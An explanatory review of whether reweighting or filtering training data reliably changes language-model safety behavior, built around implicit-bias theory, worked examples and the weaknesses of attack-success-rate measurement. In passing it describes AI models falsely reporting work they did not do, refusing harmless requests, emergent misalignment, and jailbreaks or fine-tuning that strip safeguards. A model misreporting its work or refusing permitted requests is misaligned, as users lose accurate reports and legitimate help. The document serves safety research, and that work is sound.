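# Can reweighting or filtering training data reliably change the safety behavior of large models?

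## What it means to reweight or filter training data, and to change safety behavior

A machine-learning model learns much of its behavior from the examples in its training data, so one way to make it safer is to change those examples. Developers can reweight them, making some count more and others less, or filter them, removing some entirely. Most leading laboratories that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use at least basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal information and not-safe-for-work material from the training text. Separately, Beam's developers trained a version of the model on data about the principles it should follow, then merged what it had learned into the final model.

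Giving good examples more weight may not permanently improve a model's behavior, because the effect of the weights can disappear once the model fits all its data, whereas removing examples can have a lasting effect.

### How training uses the data

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths to improve its performance. Engineers often call the strengths "weights", but their other name, "parameters", avoids confusion with the weights assigned to training examples.

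The algorithm needs a number for how bad each mistake is, and that number is the loss. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is about 0.7. If it gave that word only 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

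L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. The algorithm takes a handful of examples at a time, computes which way each parameter should move to lower the loss on those examples, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats with the next handful.

Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Safety fine-tuning teaches refusals and other safe behavior. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data with no harmful requests or answers, such as a company's customer-service records.

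A model's capacity also matters. An overparameterized model can fit every training example, and typically has far more parameters than examples. Interpolation means training until the model does fit every example, so that training error is zero. Early stopping means ending training before the model has fully fitted its data.

### One formula for reweighting and filtering

The plain average treats every example alike. To change that, a developer multiplies each loss by a weight wᵢ:

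L_w(θ) = Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

Setting every weight to 1/n gives the plain average. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, use this sum to describe a family of methods, including some that change the weights during training. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) applies the same sum to pretraining, where ℓᵢ is the next-token loss on a piece of text. In each training step, wᵢ scales the gradient of example i.

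Reweighting in the strict sense uses only positive weights and removes nothing. Its classical form is the importance weight, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines as how likely an example is under the target distribution (the conditions the model will face) divided by how likely it is under the training distribution. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of the training data but 20% of what users will ask. Each medical question then gets a weight of 20/5, or 4, and every other question gets a weight of 80/95, or about 0.84. The weighted training loss matches, on average, the loss the model will have in use, provided that only the proportions of the two groups change and the right answer to a given question stays the same.

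Often the aim is simply to give groups equal say. Take 1,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 900 pair ordinary requests with helpful answers and 100 pair harmful requests with refusals. A model that gets all 900 right and half of the 100 wrong has an overall error of only 5%. Its worst-group error, the error rate on whichever group it handles worst, is 50%. A developer who wants to change what this dataset teaches has several options, all of which amount to choosing the wᵢ:

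| Operation | Relative weight on the 900 ordinary examples | Relative weight on the 100 refusals | Distinct examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reweighting to balance the groups | 1 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Upsampling by repetition | 1 | 1 per copy, nine copies each | 1,000 |
| Subsampling the large group | 1 for a random 100, 0 for the other 800 | 1 | 200 |
| Filtering by a score that flags 50 ordinary examples | 1 for 850, 0 for the flagged 50 | 1 | 950 |

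Showing an example nine times and multiplying its loss by nine produce the same update on average. Training still proceeds differently, because the algorithm sees only a few examples at a time. A rare example with a weight of nine causes occasional large updates, while nine copies cause smaller, more frequent ones. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) attributes the instability of reweighting to this difference. Upsampling can also mean adding new examples of the same kind, which introduces content that reweighting the old ones cannot.

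In pretraining, developers more often set the share of data from each source, such as code or web pages, than the weight of each document. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) also calls this choice of data mixture "domain reweighting". Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, found that all eleven pretraining pipelines in one comparison of developers' reports used some form of data selection, and that weights on single examples were used mainly in later stages of training.

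### Why zero differs from a very small weight

Mathematically, filtering looks like an extreme case of reweighting. Wu calls data selection "a hard version of data reweighting", and *DataFlex* (2026) describes a formal scheme in which selection is reweighting with a weight of 1 for the examples that are kept and 0 for the rest.

Writing filtering as a weight of zero is correct, but it obscures the difference between a zero weight and a small positive one. An example with a weight of 0.001 still contributes to the loss, so the total can reach its minimum of zero only if the model fits that example too. A model with spare capacity and enough training time can do so. A weight of zero removes this requirement, and what the model does with the example then depends on the remaining data. Zhai and colleagues assume that every weight converges to a positive constant. Subsampling and filtering violate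 that assumption, so a proof that positive weights make no difference does not extend to deletion.

Filtering out a document gives it a weight of zero, but other documents with the same content may remain in the training data. Rathi and Radford compare two ways to filter part of a document. In loss masking, the unwanted words add nothing to the loss but remain in the context the model uses to predict later words. In removal, a placeholder replaces the words, so they are never part of the model's input. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still form some internal representation of the unwanted material.

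### Knowledge, refusal and disposition

"Safety behavior" covers at least three different things that a change to the training data may alter. Knowledge is whether the model can explain something dangerous, such as which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Refusal is whether it declines a harmful request, such as one for help reading a partner's private messages. Disposition is how the model acts when no one asks for harm. For example, a model asked to find the cheapest train ticket may admit that it checked only one website, or falsely claim that it checked them all.

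The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary European Union code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI, makes a similar distinction between a model's capabilities and its propensities, or "inclinations or tendencies". It lists offensive hacking skill as a capability and discriminatory bias as a propensity. Refusal is hard to classify as either, since a model that refuses may have all the relevant knowledge.

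Filtering can serve more than one of these purposes. Rathi and Radford filter data to limit capabilities. The European code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, mentions filtering as a way to avoid undesirable propensities and separately lists fine-tuning a model to refuse.

An unhelpful reply alone is not enough to tell which of the three has changed. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusals that stem from missing knowledge from refusals on safety grounds. A model whose developers filtered chemistry out of pretraining may decline a question about nerve agents because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Another model may decline the same question because of safety fine-tuning, even though it still has the knowledge to answer fully. The two replies can look much the same to a user, but if someone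 fine-tuned the refusals away, only the second model could give a full answer.

Refusal and disposition also have characteristic failures. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because of surface wording, as *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) notes. For example, a model might refuse to answer a question about killing weeds. Emergent misalignment is a failure of disposition in which a model behaves harmfully in many contexts after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.

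### What "reliably" requires

A developer who changes the training data, trains a model and gets a better safety score has learned only that the change worked once. The change is reliable only if its effect passes four tests.

The effect has to last through long training. If it appears early and fades as the model fits its data, the developer benefits only by stopping training at the right moment.

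A change in safety behavior has to survive later fine-tuning. Customers adapt models for their own purposes, and ordinary data might weaken a safeguard unintentionally. Other people will try to remove safeguards on purpose. Tamper resistance is how much further training a safeguard survives when someone tries to undo it. It matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because developers cannot recall such models and their safeguards are easier to remove, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Under the European code, safeguards should withstand both fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a refusal.

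The effect also has to appear in other models. Many methods use one model to score the training examples, and they may pick out examples that matter only because of that model's quirks. An effect in a small model may be absent from one a hundred times larger.

Lastly, the effect has to hold under tests other than the one used to choose the data. Suppose a developer removes the examples that most worsen a model's score on a certain list of harmful questions. The score on that list will almost certainly improve, because the data was chosen to improve it. Harmful questions from another source, or in another language, are a more informative test. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses the term "external validity" for results that can stand in for a model's behavior outside the test environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in AI testing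 in general, in which tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

### Attack success rate as a measure

The usual score for refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. To compute it, an evaluator needs a list of harmful requests, a rule for how many tries each one gets, and a judge (a person or a program) to decide which replies count as answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that any of these can make the score misleading.

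Some of the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found one for tips on using adult dating apps in a published list of 160 supposedly forbidden requests. A model that answers it gets a lower safety score, even though answering doesn't break the rules under any reasonable reading.

The number of tries matters even more. If a model answers a given request with probability p, the chance of at least one answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, a single try nearly always fails, but at least one of 392 tries, the number used for one published figure, succeeds 98% of the time. The settings of an attack also matter. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the success rate of the best single setting was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than that of all the tested settings combined.

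Judges make errors, and may make different errors on different models. The rate an evaluator should expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes lower the rate for one model and raise it for the other. This problem can affect studies of training data even when they compare a model only with its own earlier version, because fine-tuning changes the length and wording of a model's replies and so may change how often the judge misreads them.

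Evaluators that only search for stock refusal phrases and count every other reply as a success can overstate the success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which simply repeating unchanged requests scored 100% by that method, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. A yes-or-no verdict also hides replies that fall in between. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges these into two classes for its yes-or-no analysis. A model that moves from full to partial refusal would show no change in the merged figure.

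Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate measures only part of safety behavior. A model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero, so over-refusal needs to be measured too. A model can also score low because it lacks the relevant knowledge, without having learned to refuse. And because every request on the list asks for harm, the rate doesn't measure disposition, which has to be tested with ordinary tasks that the model could do dishonestly or badly.

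## Theory: why sample weights lose their effect once a model fits all its data

A model that fits every example perfectly has zero loss on each one, so its weighted loss is also zero, the minimum, whatever positive weights a developer picks. But an overparameterized model usually has many perfect fits, which can give different outputs on inputs outside the training data. Weights could still matter by influencing which of these fits training reaches, but several theorems show that they have no such influence under certain assumptions.

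The concern predates deep learning. Shimodaira warned in a 2000 paper on importance weighting that the weights can have no effect when the model can represent the true relationship in the data, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) recount in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*

### Classification and the maximum margin

The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number in an input x by a parameter and adds up the results to get a score θ·x. It outputs yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. Write the label y as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The margin of an example is y(θ·x), which is positive when the output is correct and, in that case, grows with the model's confidence. Data are linearly separable if some choice of θ gives every example a positive margin.

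With two classes, the cross-entropy loss from the previous section becomes log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. It shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. Once θ separates the data, doubling every parameter doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the parameters keep growing for as long as training lasts. Doubling them doesn't change the model's answers, because those depend only on the direction of θ, meaning the proportions between its parameters.

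In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved where that direction ends up. On separable data, gradient descent, which takes repeated small downhill steps, converges to the direction of the maximum-margin separator. This is the θ of length 1 whose smallest margin is largest. If the examples are drawn as dots, its boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest dots. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, and it extends to more than two classes.

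Sample weights lose their effect because an example's influence on the parameters shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. At a large margin m, both the loss and this influence are close to e^(−m). An example with a margin of 10 therefore has e^10, or about 22,000, times the influence of one with a margin of 20. Giving the second example a weight of 100 still leaves the first with about 220 times as much influence, and the imbalance gets worse as the parameters grow. In the end, only the examples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors, determine the direction of the separator. The separator is a sum of multiples of these examples.

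### Why copies do not move the separator

Wang and colleagues explain why weights fail by noting that the maximum-margin separator doesn't depend on how often an example appears. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it in the dataset three times. All three copies have the same margin, so the smallest margin in the dataset is unchanged for every θ. The separator is therefore also unchanged, and Soudry and colleagues' theorem, applied to the enlarged dataset, gives the same limit.

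The argument also applies to fractional weights. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 are half of 1 and 3, so using them halves the whole loss compared with using 1 and 3. This has the same effect as halving the step size, which does not change the limit. In the earlier example with 900 ordinary requests and 100 refusals, a linear classifier that separated the two groups would have the same limit whether the refusals had a weight of 1 or 9.

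Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, drew this conclusion from the theorem and then saw the effect of weights fade in experiments on image and text classifiers. A formal proof for weighted losses came from Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They allow any fixed weights between 1/M and M, for some number M. After t steps of training, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

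(log n + D(p*, w) + M) / (γ* · log t)

Here n is the number of examples and γ* is the largest achievable minimum margin. D(p*, w) measures how far the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are from p*, the share that each support vector contributes to the separator. The weights affect only the numerator. Since log t in the denominator grows without limit, the distance to the separator goes to zero for any choice of weights. Larger weights on the support vectors can make training converge faster, but to the same separator.

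Even the faster rate is slow, because log t grows slowly. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. Soudry and colleagues' formula for the parameters also implies that a support vector's margin after t steps is typically about log t plus a constant, and that a weight of 9 adds log 9, about 2.2, to that constant. This addition never disappears. It becomes negligible only once log t is much larger, and log t is still only about 14 after a million steps.

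Xu and colleagues have a weaker result for nonlinear networks. They add a small penalty on the size of the parameters (weak regularization). They assume that the network can separate the data and that multiplying all its parameters by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant, which holds for some common designs without constant terms. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the smallest margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, approaches its maximum for any bounded sample weights. However, Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many different solutions with the same maximum margin. These solutions may behave differently on new inputs, and sample weights might still influence which one training finds.

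### Squared loss: only one solution within reach

Squared loss, ½(θ·x − y)², penalizes any distance between the score and the label, including a score that is too high. It can reach exactly zero with finite parameters, so it needs a different argument. Zhai and colleagues supply one that takes only a few lines. For a linear model, each step of weighted training is

θ ← θ − η · Σ wᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

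where η is the step size. Each step adds some multiple of x₁, some multiple of x₂, and so on. The weights change the multiples, but they can't move θ in any direction that is not a combination of the inputs. Mathematicians call the set of all such combinations the span of the inputs.

From a given starting point, the model's parameters θ depend on n unknown multiples, one for each example. Fitting all the data means satisfying n equations, θ·xᵢ = yᵢ. If the inputs are linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others, training can reach exactly one solution to these equations. A model whose training error goes to zero must therefore converge to that solution, whatever sample weights were used during training. This is Zhai and colleagues' Theorem 1.

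The theory was tested by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. One run minimized the plain average loss, another used importance weights, and a third used group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. All three runs arrived at the same parameters.

Theorem 1 assumes that the training error reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove separately that it does if the steps are small enough and each weight converges to a positive constant. For fixed weights, they show that each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − η·q·λ, where η is the step size, q is the smallest weight, and λ is a positive number that depends on the inputs. If q is tiny, the bound guarantees only a slow decrease in the loss, and if q is zero, as in filtering, the factor is 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any decrease.

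Group DRO falls under the theorem because its weights changed during training but settled at positive values in this experiment. For classification, the weights don't have to settle. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) consider the separator of a given length B with the lowest weighted exponential loss, for any weights between two positive constants. Its smallest margin per unit of length falls short of the maximum by at most log(n·r)/B, where n is the number of examples and r is the ratio of the larger constant to the smaller one. For 1,000 examples with equal weights, the shortfall is at most 6.9/B. Letting the weights differ by a factor of nine raises this limit only to 9.1/B. They note that the lower limit on the weights is crucial, since without it a single example's contribution could vanish and the result could change.

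### Wide networks and weak regularization

Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to neural networks by approximating them with linear models. When a network's layers are very wide, each parameter needs to move only slightly for the network to fit its data. The output then stays close to its starting value plus the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's change times the output's initial sensitivity to it. This linearized network is a linear model with the sensitivities as its inputs, so the argument about the span applies to it.

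The hard part was to show that the approximation stays accurate throughout training while the sample weights change. The resulting difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4, so making every layer 16 times as wide halves the bound on this difference. In the limit of infinite width, the two networks give the same output on any new input of bounded size.

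Regularization that penalizes moving away from the starting parameters makes the end point of training depend on the weights, but Zhai and colleagues show that the effect is small unless the penalty is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely. If the final training loss is below some small number ε, the difference between the regularized weighted network and the ordinary unweighted one is at most on the order of √ε, apart from the gap due to finite width. In their test with six images, all three methods still reached the same point under a weak penalty. Under a penalty 100 times as strong, they reached different points, and the training loss no longer went to zero.

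With the classification loss, the linearized network no longer approximates the real one well, because the approximation holds only near the parameters' starting values and the parameters grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues therefore add a weak penalty here too. The weighted network then gives the same yes-or-no answer as the maximum-margin linearized network wherever the linearized network's confidence is high enough, and the required confidence falls as the weighted network fits its training data better.

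### A worked example with two points

Take a linear model with three parameters and two training examples, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label −1. Training uses squared loss and starts with all parameters at zero.

Many parameter settings fit both examples, including (1, −1, 0) and (0, −2, 1). But training from zero can only reach combinations a·x₁ + b·x₂, which equal (a, b, a + b). The predictions on x₁ and x₂ are then 2a + b and a + 2b, so fitting both examples requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = −1, so with any fixed positive weights and small enough steps, the model ends at (1, −1, 0).

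The weights can still greatly change the path to that solution. With weights of 10 and 1 and a step size of 0.01, the first step moves the parameters to (0.10, −0.01, 0.09). The prediction on x₂ is then +0.08. It has the wrong sign because the heavily weighted x₁ has increased the third parameter, which x₂ shares. The prediction rises to about +0.25 by step 8, then falls, turning negative at step 28 and approaching −1.

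If the developer removes x₂, training can only reach multiples of x₁. The multiple that fits is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts +0.5 on x₂. Further training will not change this prediction.

| Training | Prediction on x₂ after one step | Final parameters | Final prediction on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 1 | −0.01 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Weights of 10 and 1 | +0.08 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| x₂ removed | +0.01 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | +0.5 |

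At first, giving an example a very small weight has much the same effect as removing it. If x₁ has a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.001, with the same step size, the parameters come close to (0.5, 0, 0.5) within a few hundred steps, as they would without x₂. But x₂ still contributes to the loss, so training slowly corrects the prediction on it, and nothing else in the data opposes that correction. The prediction turns negative after about 27,000 steps and reaches −0.9 after about 180,000. Halving the weight of x₂ roughly doubles the number of steps needed, and only a weight of exactly zero prevents the correction.

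The same happens with the classification loss. Both points are support vectors, and the maximum-margin direction is again (1, −1, 0). Without x₂, the direction becomes (1, 0, 1), which puts x₂ on the positive side, so removing x₂ flips the model's final answer on it but reweighting doesn't.

### When removal changes the result

Removing an example doesn't always change the result of training. Add a third example to the two above, x₃ = (2, 0, 0) with label 1. The separator (1, −1, 0) gives it a margin of 2, while the other two have margins of 1. Because x₃ is not a support vector, deleting it changes nothing in the limit under the classification loss. Under squared loss, deleting it does change the end point, because fitting a label of exactly 1 on x₃ requires different parameters, (0.5, −1.5, 0.5). With squared loss, a deletion leaves the end point unchanged only if training on the remaining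 examples already fits the deleted example's label exactly.

The same argument applies to deleting copies. If a dataset contains nine copies of an example, deleting eight leaves the maximum-margin separator unchanged, so a filter must remove all nine to have any effect in the limit.

Training examples that have no effect on the maximum-margin separator become rarer in very high dimensions. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) shows that in sufficiently overparameterized linear models, all training points are usually support vectors. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) identifies further conditions under which this happens with high probability, so that the maximum-margin separator coincides with the smallest solution that fits the labels exactly. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) checks for this by leaving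 out each point in turn, fitting the rest exactly with the smallest possible parameters, and predicting the missing label. If every prediction lies between −1 and 1, all the points are support vectors. The two-point example passes this check, with predictions of +0.5 and −0.5. Deleting a support vector generally moves the separator, though sometimes only a little.

Removing examples can also change which pattern a model relies on. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analyze data in which a misleading cue gives the right label for most examples. For instance, a classifier for harmful requests might be trained on data where the word "kill" appears in harmful requests and not in harmless ones, with a few exceptions such as a gardener asking how to kill weeds. The model can rely on the word and memorize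 the exceptions, or it can rely on the request's meaning. If meaning is harder to read from the data than a single word, a model that relies on meaning will have to memorize some share of all the examples.

The maximum-margin separator is, up to scale, the smallest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Each memorized example makes θ larger, so training favors the pattern that leaves fewer examples to memorize, which here is the word. Giving the exceptions more weight doesn't change how many there are, so training still favors the word. Subsampling the majority makes training favor meaning instead, because relying on meaning then leaves fewer examples to memorize.

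Sagawa and colleagues prove that a sufficiently overparameterized linear model can do worse than guessing on its worst group, whether or not its training examples are weighted. When at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the misleading cue, and the cue is much less noisy than the real signal, the model's worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability. Under similar conditions, a small model that cannot memorize its training data has a worst-group error below 1/4 when trained with weights.

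### The assumptions behind these results

All of this requires a model that can fit every example. If a dataset contains the same request twice, once with an answer and once with a refusal, no model can fit both, and the weights determine how likely each response is. If the answer has a weight of 3 and the refusal a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when the model answers with a probability of 75%. Xu and colleagues show that when only part of a dataset is separable, the weights do determine the solution on the rest. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting on inseparable data. Language model pretraining data is full of such conflicts, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents.

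The theorems also describe the limit of very long training. Zhai and colleagues ran their six-image test with the classification loss for 10 million passes through the data, and the directions of the weighted and unweighted models still differed by about 0.06. The difference stopped shrinking because the loss became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, which stopped training. Early stopping leaves a larger difference, and with some other loss functions the weights affect the model even in the limit.

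The argument also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, is the de facto standard in deep learning according to Baek and colleagues, but Soudry and colleagues found that it does not converge to the same separator. When Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, it still maximizes a margin, but relative to the largest single parameter instead of the length of θ. Copying an example would not move that separator either. When Adam uses one example at a time, Baek and colleagues find that the limit depends on the dataset in a more complicated way, though they prove that it is the ordinary maximum-margin separator for one special family of datasets. The argument about copies therefore does not automatically carry over to Adam as developers use it.

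The results for wide networks are the most open to doubt because they rely on linearization. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that their findings may not transfer to ordinary networks, whose internal features change substantially during training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) avoids linearization by studying a small model with trainable features. With squared loss and enough dimensions to fit every label, the model reaches the same final outputs on the training examples with and without weights. But it gives each training example its own freely adjustable features and ignores the input, so it can't predict what the weighted or unweighted version would output for a new example.

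## Theory: conditions under which sample weights keep their effect

Sample weights lose their effect when a model fits all its training data, trains for a very long time, and uses a standard loss with little or no regularization. Changing any one of these conditions can restore the effect, at least for a while. Language models don't fit all their data in pretraining, and fine-tuning often stops before they do.

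### Stopping early

Sample weights can change the order in which a model learns even when they don't change where training ends. Zhao and Thrampoulidis calculate this order for their small model, in which every training example has its own adjustable features. The model must reproduce a table of labels with one row for each class and one column for each example. Singular value decomposition splits this table into separate patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value.

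With two common classes and two rare ones, there are three patterns to learn. If each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one, the pattern that distinguishes the two common classes has strength √R, the pattern that separates common from rare has strength √((R + 1)/2), and the pattern that distinguishes the two rare classes has strength 1. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that when the parameters start very small, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength. Learning to distinguish the rare classes therefore takes √R times as long as learning to distinguish the common ones. This ratio is about 3.2 at R = 10 and grows without limit as the imbalance increases.

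Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency nearly removes the delay. The slowest pattern then takes 13% longer than the fastest at an imbalance of R = 10, and at most about 41% longer at any imbalance.

The same order appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits apart by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. So the weights would largely determine whether the network recognized the rare digits in its training data if training stopped at step 100, but they would matter much less by step 200.

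The small model correctly predicts the order in which the network learns these distinctions, but not the timing. It predicts that separating common digits from rare ones takes about 1.35 times as long as telling the common digits apart, but in the network it took nearly four times as long. One likely reason is that the network used cross-entropy and Adam, while the model uses squared loss and plain gradient descent. The results also depended on which digits were rare. When they were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start.

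In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), sample weights likewise changed an image classifier's answers early in training but not after many passes through the data. Stopping early doesn't always help, though. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier comparisons on real applications in which weighting methods did not significantly beat plain training even with early stopping.

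### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues argue that weights fail in classification because of the loss function, and not because the model has too many parameters. They replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy, which eventually makes any fixed weight too small to matter, with a polynomial one. Above some margin β, their loss on an example with margin m is

1 / [m − (β − 1)]^α

With α and β both equal to 1, the loss is 1/m and an example's influence is 1/m². An example with a margin of 10 then has four times the influence of one with a margin of 20. Under cross-entropy, it would have about 22,000 times the influence. Doubling all the parameters doesn't change the factor of four, so if the example with a margin of 20 has a weight of 100, it keeps 25 times the influence of the other throughout training.

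For a linear classifier on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction θ of length 1 that gives every example a positive margin and minimizes

Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α

The weights affect the final classifier because they appear in this expression, but the starting point, β, and the shape of the loss below β do not affect it.

In the two-point example from the previous section, cross-entropy gives the direction (1, −1, 0) for any positive weights. The polynomial loss with α = 1 and weights of 10 and 1 gives about (1, −0.73, 0.27), which makes the margin of x₁ 2.7 times that of x₂. The new input (1, 1, 0) is equally similar to both training examples. It lies exactly on the cross-entropy boundary, but the weighted polynomial classifier puts it on the side of x₁.

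The usual importance weights are too weak for this loss. Wang and colleagues study two classes whose examples form clusters in a space with far more dimensions than examples. The common class has τ times as many training examples as the rare one, but the two are equally frequent in testing, so the usual weight on the rare class would be τ. With α = 1, they prove that if the cluster centers are far enough from zero, a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³ gives a test error that goes to zero as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough, because it nearly ignores the rare class.

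The cube comes from how fast margins grow. In so many dimensions, examples are almost at right angles to each other, so an example's margin m grows mainly through its own influence, w/m², where w is its weight. After a given amount of training, m is then proportional to the cube root of w, and so is the influence. For the rare class to have as much total influence as a class τ times its size, the cube root of w must equal τ. With 900 ordinary examples and 100 refusals, τ is 9, so each refusal needs a weight of about 729 instead of 9.

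Wang and colleagues also tested image networks trained past 100% training accuracy. Their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy, although they raised the weights only to the power of 1.5 or 2, the largest exponents that kept training stable. Cross-entropy with subsampling was also highly competitive.

Other changes to the loss can work too. According to Zhai and colleagues, dividing each class's score by its own constant changes the solution that training converges to, while adding a constant to the score changes only the path to that solution. But developers normally train language models with ordinary cross-entropy, so adding weights to it brings none of these benefits.

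### Regularization that prevents a perfect fit

A penalty on large parameters makes the end point depend on the weights, because the model must trade a close fit on one example against a close fit on another. For a linear model that starts at zero and uses squared loss, Zhai and colleagues give the end point as

θ* = (XQXᵀ + μI)⁻¹ XQy

Here the columns of X are the inputs, y contains the labels, Q is a diagonal matrix of the weights, I is the identity matrix, and μ is the strength of the penalty. As μ shrinks to zero, Q cancels out whenever the model can fit every label. For the two-point example, the formula gives these predictions on x₁ and x₂, whose labels are 1 and −1:

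| Penalty μ | Equal weights of 1 | Weights of 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 and −0.990 | 0.999 and −0.990 |
| 1 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0.92 and −0.42 |

As the bound in the previous section implies, the weights matter only in the last row, where the model fits at least one training label badly. Zhai and colleagues use that bound to explain why strongly regularized models in earlier experiments kept good worst-group results but lost significant training accuracy.

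### Too few parameters to fit everything

Weights also keep their effect when the model is too small to fit its data. This can happen even with a large network if the developer retrains only its last layer. The earlier layers then supply a fixed list of features for each example, and the last layer is a linear model with one parameter per feature. *Thumb on the Scale* analyzes this case for squared loss and two classes with normally distributed features. The key quantity is δ, the number of features divided by the number of examples.

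When δ is close to zero, the best weight for the rare class is the usual ratio of class sizes. As δ grows, that weight becomes too small. If the rare class makes up a share π of the data, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

This formula applies only if δ is less than 2π. For 1,000 examples, of which 100 are refusals, it gives:

| Features | δ | Weight that equalizes the error rates |
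|---|---|---|
| Very few | Near 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 150 | 0.15 | 33 |
| 200 or more | 0.20 or more | None |

The limit of 200 is the number of examples left after subsampling the ordinary examples to match the number of refusals. Once a linear model has enough features to fit this balanced subset exactly, no finite weight can equalize the two error rates on new data. Weights therefore stop working long before the model can fit all 1,000 examples.

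Below this limit, weighting works better than subsampling because it doesn't throw away data. Suppose there are 100 features and the center of each class is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The formulas in *Thumb on the Scale* then give an error rate of about 5.0% on both classes with the best weight, and 9.1% with subsampling. So the advantage of removal in the previous section depends on the model being able to fit all the training data.

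The number of features can also overstate how much the last layer can fit. In two image tasks, two or three combinations of features accounted for 99% of the variation in the last layer's inputs. When data were scarce, using that smaller number in the formula gave a better guide to the best weight than the ratio of class sizes did. A last layer that looks large enough to fit all the training data may therefore still respond to weights.

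### Pretraining: one pass over conflicting text

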